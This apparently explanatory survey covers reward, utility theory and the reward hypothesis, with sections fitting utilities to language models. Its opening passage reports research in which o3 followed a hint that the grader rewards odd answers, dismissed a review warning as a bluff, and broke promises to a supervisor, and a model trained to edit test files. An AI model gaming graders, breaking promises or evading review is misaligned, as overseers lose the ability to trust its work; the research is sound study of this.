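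*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* gives a model nearly the choice described in Turner's definition. The prompt contains an instruction to give an even number and a hint that the grader rewards odd ones. A late training checkpoint of o3 followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the prompt described this as misaligned or included a warning that people would review its reasoning, and in one such case it wrote that the warning was probably a bluff. However, the hint is also part of the prompt, so a model might take it for the real instruction or for a trap.

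Højmark and colleagues met the same difficulty when they stated a grader's preference in the prompt, so they instead used training to change the model's beliefs before the test. They wrote about 4,600 invented documents describing what the grader prefers, and as many describing what another party prefers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader likes double quotation marks in code and users like single ones, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave. If each copy then writes code the way its grader supposedly likes it, its beliefs about the grader are guiding its behaviour. The two parties' preferences must conflict, because a helpful model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

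Across 14 coding tests, o3 became more likely to side with the grader during training, while its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The researchers then tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model needed a tool, but to get it, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
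|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The same method can help test whether specification gaming is separate from aiming at reward. Redwood Research had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on programming tasks until it learned to edit the test files. On one choice of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. The documents did not mention the tricks these models had learned. Training that taught the models to game tests therefore also made them more responsive to graders in general, which is evidence against a clean separation between specification gaming and aiming at reward.

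The o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid modification, and it does not test whether a model wants the reward number itself.

Some evidence comes from the internals of newer models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. At least some of that model's success in training therefore depended on representing the grader, which the coin-running agent could not do. None of this contradicts Turner's claim that reward is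 not by definition the goal. But his expectation that reward would remain a minor motive looks less secure for language models than it did for robots with buttons.

### Reward as evidence of something else

An agent can also learn from reward without having reward as its goal, if it treats the signal as information about what is valuable. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a chess-playing agent that could rig its own reward sensor. An agent that maximises the reported reward will rig it if it can. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead assumes that a judge assigns a number u(s) to each state s of the world, and uses the reported reward r to infer which function u the judge has. The value of an action a is

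V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s),

summed over states, rewards and possible functions u. B stands for the agent's beliefs about which state and reported reward will follow, and C for its beliefs about the judge.

This alone does not help. Suppose the agent thinks it two-thirds likely that the judge gives a lost game −1 and one-third likely that the judge gives it +1, while a neutral position counts as 0 either way. The agent could manufacture evidence for a goal that is easier to reach by losing on purpose and rigging the sensor to report 1. A report of 1 after a loss fits only the second hypothesis, so the agent would become certain that the judge gives losses +1, and the plan would have a value of 1.

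Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions after which B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward: the reports the agent predicts must match what its current beliefs about the judge imply. After the rigged loss, the agent predicts a report of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the judge give that report a probability of only one-third. The rule excludes the plan. An honest loss is still allowed and has a value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position. For all permitted actions, the formula reduces to

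V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s).

The reported reward is no longer part of the agent's objective, so the agent has no incentive to fake it. The agent can still learn from the report it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside should not change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

In a simulation with 20 states, the ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a rigged sensor, while the constrained agent usually had only states with unrigged sensors to choose from. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the designer must supply a few states in which the signal is certain to be genuine.

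De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes a similar account of human and animal minds. Theories of reward usually assume that the same quantity both teaches the mind and is what the mind pursues. He argues instead that simple innate signals, such as the taste of sugar, teach the mind, while the mind pursues "basic value", a quantity that it estimates and tries to obtain. He compares these signals to the pattern of light on the retina, which updates someone's estimate of how far away a tree is, although the estimate is about the tree. Just as a person who knows that she is looking at an optical illusion can discount what she sees, an agent that knows it produced its own reward signal can discount the signal. Reflection can also correct estimates of basic value directly, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

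Neither account describes how developers train current language models. A policy-gradient update is the same whether the reward is real or faked, so if a model happens to find a way to fake it, training will reinforce that behavior regardless of what the model would have inferred from the evidence.

An agent that treats reward as evidence still depends on the quality of that evidence. De Font-Reaulx notes that standard learning rules still find the right values if the signal is correct on average, but not if it is systematically misleading. If healthy eating has basic value and sweetness is the signal, the learner ends up overvaluing sugar. An app that took Ana's minutes as evidence of what she enjoys would have no reason to fake them, because fake minutes carry no information about her. But minutes recorded while she slept on the sofa would still mislead it, even if the timer was accurate.

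## What a utility function represents

A utility function can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms, stated by von Neumann and Morgenstern. The axioms concern preferences over gambles, where a sure thing counts as a gamble with a single prize.

Suppose Ana has a free evening and might get a film, an hour of reading or nothing to do at all. The axioms require the following of her:

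- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers the film to reading, she also prefers a coin toss between the film and nothing to a coin toss between reading and nothing. The same goes for a weighted coin and for any other prize in place of nothing.
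- Continuity: if she ranks the film above reading and reading above nothing, then some chance of the film, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good to her as reading.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because being indifferent between two options differs from having no view about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) asks whether someone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. If Ana has the film and prefers the film to the book, the book to a puzzle and the puzzle to the film, she will pay ten cents to swap the film for the puzzle, ten more to swap the puzzle for the book, and ten more to get the film back, losing thirty cents to end up where she started.

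The independence axiom made early readers sceptical of the whole theory, according to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, but the reasoning behind it is simple. If the coin comes up tails, Ana gets nothing whichever gamble she chose, so only heads can matter, and on heads she would rather have the film. Someone who wants an extra euro but would accept no risk of death for it, however small, violates continuity. An observer could never prove this violation from the person's choices, because someone who refuses a one-in-a-billion risk might still accept one in a trillion. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) accordingly notes that continuity has no content for a finite collection of options.

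Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u that gives preferred gambles higher numbers and gives every gamble the weighted average of its prizes:

u(gamble) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, there is a function u such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where the x's are the prizes and the p's are their probabilities. They also proved that any two functions that represent the same preferences in this way differ only by a positive affine transformation.

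### A scale for one evening

An interviewer can find Ana's utilities with the standard gamble. The interviewer assigns 0 to nothing and 1 to the film, then offers Ana a choice between the hour of reading and a gamble that yields the film with probability p and nothing otherwise. Ana chooses reading at p = 0.5 and the gamble at p = 0.9. The interviewer tries values in between until Ana has no preference, which happens at p = 0.7. Reading therefore has the same utility as that gamble, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

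The scale also predicts choices that the interviewer has not asked about. Suppose Ana is indifferent between a podcast and a 40% chance of the film, so the podcast gets 0.4. A coin toss between the film and the podcast has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, the same as reading, so she should be indifferent between the toss and reading. By independence, she won't mind if the interviewer replaces the podcast in the toss with a 40% chance of the film. That makes a 70% chance of the film overall, which she likes as much as reading. If she would much rather read than take the toss, her preferences violate an axiom and no utility function fits all of them.

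The 0.7 reflects her attitude to uncertainty as well as how much she likes reading. Someone who enjoys books and films as much as she does but hates uncertainty would require a better chance of the film, so reading would get a higher number.

| Scale | Nothing | Reading | Film | Chance of the film that matches reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 70% |
| 4u + 1 | 1 | 3.8 | 5 | 70% |
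| 10u − 8 | −8 | −1 | 2 | 70% |
| u² | 0 | 0.49 | 1 | 49% |

The first three scales represent the same preferences. Squaring keeps the order of the sure options but gets the gambles wrong.

On each of those three scales, reading lies 70% of the way from nothing to the film, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Reading has a negative number on the third scale, so a utility below zero doesn't mean that an option is bad. The film isn't worth 1.4 times as much as reading either, because the ratio is 1.3 on the second scale. Nobody can compare two people's utilities without a common unit. If Ben's preferences match Ana's exactly, reading gets 0.7 for both of them, even if Ben would love the film and Ana would find it only the least bad option.

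### Causes and motives

Ana doesn't need to have the number 0.7 in her head. The interviewer computed it from her answers, and would have got the same number if she had answered from habit, after long thought or on her sister's instructions. There is a separate dispute about what lies behind the choices. Economists often equate preferring with being disposed to choose, whereas most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* argues that preferences in economics, too, are subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. Even on that view, the preference rather than the number helps cause the choices, and 3.8 on a different scale would represent that preference as well as 0.7.

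A person who sacrifices herself for others still has a utility function. If Ana would run into a burning house to save two children, knowing that she would die, she prefers the outcome in which they live and she dies to the one in which she lives and they die. Any function that represents her preferences gives the first outcome a higher number. She maximises her utility by saving the children, but that doesn't mean she is selfish or that dying is good for her.

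The economist Hodgson counts this flexibility against the theory. He argues that many experiments have refuted the claim that people maximise their own payoff, whereas the claim that they maximise utility can accommodate altruism only by becoming unfalsifiable. He also argues that the utility claim gives no causal explanation of behaviour. He is right about causes, but whether the claim is falsifiable depends on how one describes the options. If an experimenter fixes "film", "book" and "puzzle" as the options in advance, a cycle of choices among them refutes the claim. A defender can always reply that a film chosen over a book is a different option from a film chosen over a puzzle, but then no choices could refute the claim.

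### Utility follows an ordering, reward precedes a policy

A utility function describes an existing ordering, whereas a designer sets the reward before there is a trained policy to describe. A reward function can still express somebody's preferences. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preference relation it stands for. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* derives rewards from such a relation, held by either the agent or its designer, using one further axiom. If the preferences are the designer's, these rewards represent what the designer wants. Finding the trained system's own utility function, if it has one, requires looking at its choices.

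### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 language models released up to 2024. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, showed a model two at a time and made it answer "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. Since the answers varied, they assumed that an outcome's utility fluctuates around a mean μ with a variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is then

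P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best matched all the answers.

The spacing of Ana's numbers came from gambles, but here it comes from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. This doesn't guarantee that a gamble's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including lotteries among the options, and found that the gap between the two values was smaller in more capable models.

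Other signs of coherence grew with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, and the fitted utilities predicted unseen choices better than they did in small models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in these models, some of them disturbing. They fitted curves to the utilities of different numbers of lives and computed from these that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

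### Later tests of coherence

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will seem to have complete preferences whichever it picks. GPT-4o always answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, even when the options were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and averaging over the two orders gives a 50–50 split. Their interpretation is convincing here, because GPT-4o always chose the car over $1,000 and always chose $10,000 over the car. But a forced choice can also hide the lack of a settled ranking. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", these answers made up between 48% and 100% of each model's stated preferences. "Depends" is closer to having no settled ranking than to indifference.

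Averaging can also turn cyclic preferences into a transitive ranking. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 60%, which is a cycle. With the questions in another order, it picks B over A 60% of the time, C over B 60% and A over C 90%, which is a cycle in the opposite direction. Averaged across the two orders, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 65% of the time, which is a transitive ranking.

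Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using twelve sets of questions per model. In 60% of the sets, a single ranking agreed with the majority choice for every pair, and in 13% it agreed with at least 90% of the choices for every pair. After averaging, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the model's individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also combined repeated answers and both orders of the options, so their low rate of cycles describes averages.

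Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason first, which probably made them look less coherent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four axioms and found that models complied with them more when they reasoned before answering. Coherence also depends on what the choice is about. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, 2025) tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off that concern AI systems themselves, such as shutdown or the loss of computing hardware. Only 10% of the combinations of model and topic showed meaningful coherence, and 54% showed no detectable trade-off. The 54% figure is weaker evidence of incoherence, because a model that refused shutdown whatever it was offered in return would still have perfectly transitive preferences.

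Results were much more consistent for investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets with stated returns and risks. A language model scores each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is mathematically identical to a standard model of noisy choice in which the scores are utilities. Any language model therefore has "utilities" for a single menu of options, and coherence depends on whether those utilities stay the same when the menu changes. The models' rankings of the assets were almost perfectly transitive. However, moving an option to another position or adding a clearly worse third option changed how strongly a model preferred one asset to another, and could change its choice when it was nearly indifferent.

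The task in which a choice is embedded has a larger effect on fitted utilities. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) refitted utilities for 50 outcomes while five models answered a bare question or worked on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order stayed broadly the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. The models may have been guessing what each kind of author would say, and the study does not separate this from a change in preference.

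The exchange rate between a typical pair of outcomes was about 2.5 times as high in one context as in another. These rates are ratios of utilities, so they depend on which outcome is given a utility of 0. Trhlik and colleagues used "no change" in every context. This choice does not affect the changes in rank.

### From predicting choices to explaining them

A good fit shows that one set of numbers can summarise a model's choices and predict further choices of the same kind. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the numbers also predict effort. Their fitted utilities predicted 94% of unseen choices across seven models. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know the promised outcome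 compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked high with entries written for one it ranked low. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 51% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 77% of the time, so the models had room to improve. They also took the sponsor into account, since their work got worse when the money would go to a plainly harmful cause. A model's stated preference between two outcomes is therefore poor evidence that it will work harder for the one it prefers, at least on short writing tasks.

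Showing that a utility helps cause a model's choices requires an intervention. Mazeika and colleagues could read approximate utilities from a model's internal activations, but the model might not use that information when it chooses. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports that Gilg and colleagues found an internal representation of preference that predicts choices across tasks and personas and can be used to control them. In those models, something like a utility helps produce the choice between two options, which could not have been established just by showing that a utility function fits the choices well.

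## When a preference ordering can be written as rewards

A utility function assigns one number to Ana's whole evening, while a reward function assigns a number to each step. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. If he is right, a designer can in principle express any goal she has for a machine as a reward function. The hypothesis doesn't address whether training would then produce a machine that pursues that goal.

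*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and three colleagues, gives the exact conditions under which a preference ordering can be written as rewards. They start from preferences over histories and over gambles on histories. A history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did at each step. The environment only affects how likely each history is.

If the preferences satisfy the four utility axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). One could then define the reward for a step t after history h as the gain in utility that the step brings:

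r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by t. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the hypothesis holds almost trivially. But calculating them may require a complete memory of the past. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, and for these the four axioms are not enough.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and his co-authors call the extra condition temporal γ-indifference. Their simplest example involves two histories with equal chances and a step that has to come before one of them. The agent must not care which one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ana watches a film or reads, and on one of the two results she has to wash the dishes first. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between washing up before the film and washing up before the book, however much she prefers the film. Either way she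 has a 50% chance of each activity and a 50% chance of dishes. With ~ for indifference,

½(t·h₁) + ½h₂ ~ ½(t·h₂) + ½h₁.

If washing up would make her miss the start of the film, while the book can wait, she violates the axiom.

That version has no discounting. In general each step t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and the history that begins with t has a chance of p = 1/(1 + γ(t)) instead of ½:

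p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A.

In terms of utility, putting t first must shrink the gap between any two continuations A and B by the factor γ(t). To get from here to rewards, give the empty history a utility of 0 and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Take A to be any history h and B to be the empty history. Writing out the expected utilities and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

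u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this to each step in turn gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. This is the usual return, except that the discount can vary from step to step, as Silviu Pitis proposed in 2019. Conversely, preferences that fit such a formula satisfy all five axioms.

Suppose the film has a utility of 1, reading 0.7 and the dishes −0.1, and the discount for the dishes is 0.5. Doing the dishes and then watching the film has a utility of −0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, and doing the dishes and then reading has a utility of −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.25. Doing the dishes first therefore shrinks the gap between the film and reading from 0.3 to 0.15. An interviewer could find the discount by asking about doing the dishes twice, which has a utility of −0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.15. This is 1.5 times the utility of doing them once, and subtracting 1 from that ratio gives the discount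 of 0.5.

Fixing the empty history at 0 uses up the freedom to add a constant, so the rewards can change only by a positive factor.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a related condition, memorylessness, which is easier to check against one's own preferences. It requires that which of two continuations is better not depend on what came before. This leads to the same formula, with a multiplier that can exceed 1, so later rewards may count for more. A stronger condition sets every multiplier to 1, so the rewards add up. If only the starting point and the end matter, as in chess but not in figure skating, the utility of a history is the difference between two potentials, the same form as the shaping rewards for the maze.

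### A task that no Markov reward can express

Rewards can easily express the goal of following one particular policy. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, the designer can give +1 for each action that the policy would take and −1 for any other. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when a designer would accept any of several policies, and whether a reward function can then give every acceptable policy a higher expected return than every unacceptable one.

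For example, a station display might show the temperature every morning and every evening, in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Its designer does not mind which unit it uses, as long as it uses the same one both times. Morning and evening alternate whatever the display shows. The four possible policies are CC, CF, FC and FF, where the first letter is the morning unit and the second is the evening unit. The designer accepts CC and FF but not CF or FC.

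Let m be the discounted number of mornings and e the discounted number of evenings. The display cannot affect the time of day, so m and e are the same under every policy. The expected returns are

V(CC) = m r(morning, C) + e r(evening, C)
V(FF) = m r(morning, F) + e r(evening, F)
V(CF) = m r(morning, C) + e r(evening, F)
V(FC) = m r(morning, F) + e r(evening, C).

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

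V(CC) + V(FF) = V(CF) + V(FC).

If CC and FF each had a higher return than both CF and FC, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of the four rewards can express what the designer wants.

Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the two actions must differ, and show that it can't be expressed as rewards, whatever the discount factor and transitions. If the designer rewarded Celsius both times, FF would be the worst of the four policies, although she likes it as much as CC.

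Her preferences violate the fifth axiom. She prefers a Celsius evening after a Celsius morning and a Fahrenheit evening after a Fahrenheit morning. Under the axiom, the morning can reduce how strongly she prefers one evening to the other, but it cannot reverse that preference, because a discount cannot be negative.

To see how often this happens, the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets may not resemble what designers want, so these rates are weak evidence about practice. The researchers also give a fast algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given task or determines that none exists. They prove that a task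 can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so the designer needs to know where her agent will operate.

Abel and Ho later said the impossibility result holds in every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with a single situation, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest always works.

### Promises and longer memories

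Promises have the same structure as the station display. Ana would rather spend Saturday at the cinema than carry boxes, unless she has promised to help a friend move. A designer who wants a household robot to behave the same way can't do it by adding a large penalty for breaking promises if the reward is computed only from Saturday's events, because that reward is the same whether or not the robot made a promise on Monday.

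The usual remedy is to add more of the past to the description of the situation. "Saturday, having promised" and "Saturday, free" are then two situations with separate rewards. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) uses this approach for an agent that sees an image of a grid and has to visit several items. The image shows which item the agent is standing on, but not which ones it has already visited. A reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through the task, supplies this information. Likewise, the designer of the station display can treat evenings after a Celsius morning and evenings after a Fahrenheit morning as different situations, and give a reward of 1 whenever the units match.

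This works if the designer knows which parts of the past matter. Recording everything is rarely practical because the number of possible records grows quickly. Ten days of the display already allow 2²⁰, about a million. Abel and colleagues mention this growth as one reason to concentrate on Markov rewards. Adding memory also makes the reward hypothesis less informative, because once the situation includes the whole history, any preferences that satisfy the four utility axioms can be written as rewards equal to the gain in utility at each step.

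### Values with no common scale

Memory does not help someone who cannot rank two options at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes this problem from the philosopher Ruth Chang. There may be no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Chang observes that a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't be greater without being greater in some particular respect.

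A reward function always ranks two options or ties them exactly. If the walk and the breakfast were exactly tied for Ana, adding one euro to the walk would make her prefer it. If she has no common scale for comparing them, she may still be undecided after the euro is added. A designer could let the agent choose either option in such cases, but the reward function would then misrepresent her view as indifference.

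"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" lists the reward hypothesis as the third dogma. Its three authors, who had all worked on the 2021 impossibility result, concede that the hypothesis hardly deserves the name, since Sutton meant it to organise people's thinking. They would abandon the other two dogmas, which are the field's focus on environments and its habit of treating learning as finished once an agent has found a solution. They would keep the reward hypothesis, but want designers to remember that any goal written as a Markov reward function must satisfy all five axioms.

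### Absolute priorities

An engineer may want a robot to avoid injuring people above all else, and only then to work quickly. Suppose she gives each injury a reward of −1,000,000 and each finished job +1. A policy that finishes one more job but adds a one-in-ten-million chance of injury gains 1 and loses 0.1 on average, so it has the higher expected return. A bigger penalty lowers the risk the robot will take for a job, but never to zero. Her preferences violate continuity, because no amount of extra work can make up for even a tiny added chance of injury.

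In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three utility axioms still have a utility function, but it may need to give each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single number. The lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, so the second entry matters only if the first entries are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to sequences of steps. It assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. That outcome gets (−1, 0), and each safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility.

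Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of injury and an ordinary utility of 100 if all goes well. Its expected utility is (−0.01, 99). A slower plan has a 0.9% chance of injury and an ordinary utility of 1 if all goes well, so its expected utility is (−0.009, 0.991). The slower plan is preferred because its first entry is higher. The second entries would matter only if both plans carried exactly the same risk.

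Much of the standard theory still holds after this change. With suitable discounting, some policy that depends only on the current situation and uses no randomness is still best from every starting point. However, Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals without any trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. Nearly everything a robot does near people changes the risk of injury a little, so exact ties would be rare, speed would hardly ever count, and the engineer's robot might never move. They add that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. With finitely many policies to compare, there is a smallest difference in risk between any two that are not equally safe, so a large enough penalty for injury makes even that difference outweigh any gain in speed.

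### Several rewards with minimum levels

A single reward can represent many goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed formula can combine an animal's drives into one number, and that the description of the situation can include anything that changes their relative importance. Minimum requirements are harder to represent this way when they apply to averages.

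*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives an abstract example that can be restated with a factory. The factory's owner wants as much profit as possible, provided that expected emissions stay within a limit. Running hard brings a profit of 1 and exceeds the limit by 1. Running clean brings no profit and stays below the limit by 1. A coin toss between the two has an expected profit of 0.5 and expected emissions exactly at the limit, so the owner prefers it to the certainty of running hard, which exceeds the limit.

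Now suppose the factory carries out its choice only if a second coin lands heads, and otherwise runs clean. Choosing the toss gives an expected profit of 0.25 and keeps emissions below the limit. Choosing to run hard gives 0.5 and exactly meets the limit, so it is now the better choice. This reversal violates independence, because the second coin should not change the ranking.

Bowling and his co-authors respond by questioning the goal. They argue that the best way to continue after some history should not depend on pasts that could have happened but didn't. After heads, the factory may run hard only because it would have had a clean day on tails. A limit on actual emissions over the year avoids this dependence, because the situation can include a record of emissions so far.

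Several rewards can nevertheless express some tasks that one cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each action a list of rewards and accepts a policy if every total reaches a minimum. For the station display, let the first reward be +1 for Celsius in the morning and −1 for Celsius in the evening, let the second be its negative, and let Fahrenheit get 0 for both. Both totals must be at least −1. If the display starts in the morning and γ is 0.9, the expected totals are as follows:

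| Policy | First total | Second total | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.53 | −0.53 | Yes |
| FF | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| CF | 5.26 | −5.26 | No |
| FC | −4.74 | 4.74 | No |
| Random unit each time | 0.26 | −0.26 | Yes |

The two rewards separate the four original policies correctly. Miura proves that such a list of rewards exists for every set of policies that never choose at random, as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. The last row shows a risk of using such a list in training. A display that picks its unit at random passes the test, although its morning and evening units differ half the time, because its errors in the two directions nearly cancel on average.

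These difficulties also arise in broad classes of tasks, not only in the invented examples of displays and factories. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. A single Markov reward cannot express most tasks of each kind.

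### Whose preferences the rewards express

The preferences in Bowling and colleagues' theorem can belong to the agent or to its designer. Rewards depend on what the agent observes if the preferences are the agent's, but can also depend on things only the designer observes if they are hers. For example, she could log the morning units and reward the station display for matching them, even if the display has no memory. CC and FF would then both rank above CF and FC, which is impossible with rewards based only on what the display observes.

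The theorem shows that a suitable reward function exists, but the designer still has to find it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the designer's true reward function, which expresses her preferences over outcomes, is too complex to write down exactly. The agent therefore optimises a proxy, which the designer might infer from people's choices. Even if her preferences satisfy all five axioms, the proxy could rank outcomes differently than she does.

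Abel and Ho borrow the distinction in linguistics between a sentence's form and its meaning. They liken rewards to the form, and the preferences over policies that the rewards express to the meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event, and two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order likewise have the same meaning. A single reward has no meaning until one decides how rewards combine. For instance, one of their examples is the reward sequence 2, −1, 0, 4. Without discounting, it totals 5, which is better than the 4 from the sequence 4, 0, 0, 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, the totals are 2 and 4, so the second sequence is better.

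This account fits rewards that a designer writes down to state what she wants. It fits less well when she chooses a reward because it helps the agent learn. The best internal reward for the simulated bird gave novelty far more weight than eating, although its designer cared only about worms. That reward still ranks policies, but nobody held the preferences that ranking implies. The minutes in Ana's app also rank policies, but anyone who treats that ranking as a preference needs separate evidence of whether it is Ana's, the company's or nobody's.

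## The discount factor and the discounting of wellbeing

Changing γ from 1 to 0.5 reversed the ranking of two reward sequences, so whoever picks γ helps decide which policies count as good. In reinforcement learning, that choice usually has little to do with whether later rewards matter less. Welfare economists use a similar number, but they choose it mainly by asking whether later wellbeing matters less.

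### What γ does in training

Discounting keeps sums finite. An app that holds Ana for 50 minutes every night forever and one that holds her for 60 both have an infinite undiscounted return, so neither beats the other. With γ = 0.9 the returns are 500 and 600. If no single reward exceeds r_max, the return cannot exceed

r_max + γr_max + γ²r_max + … = r_max / (1 − γ).

Discounting also makes value estimates converge. Many algorithms repeatedly replace their estimate of a situation's value with the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the situation that follows. Suppose one situation repeats forever with a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. The true value is 10. If the first guess is 0, the updates give 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, so the error shrinks from 10 to 9 to 8.1 to 7.29. With γ = 1, the estimate would rise by 1 at every update without limit. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in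 *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that discounting ensures convergence for any number of situations. Each round of updates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, a property called contraction, so the estimates reach the same answer from any starting guess.

A lower γ also reduces noise. The return that follows tonight's recommendation includes random variation from every later night, and discounting shrinks that variation. But discounting introduces bias, because it shrinks the real later effects of tonight's recommendation too.

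The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, but rewards beyond it still count, and a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37. The table's figures for the spread of the return are for rewards that vary independently and by the same amount at each step.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Standard deviation of the return (one reward = 1) | Updates that cut the error to 1% |
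|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 2.3 | 44 |
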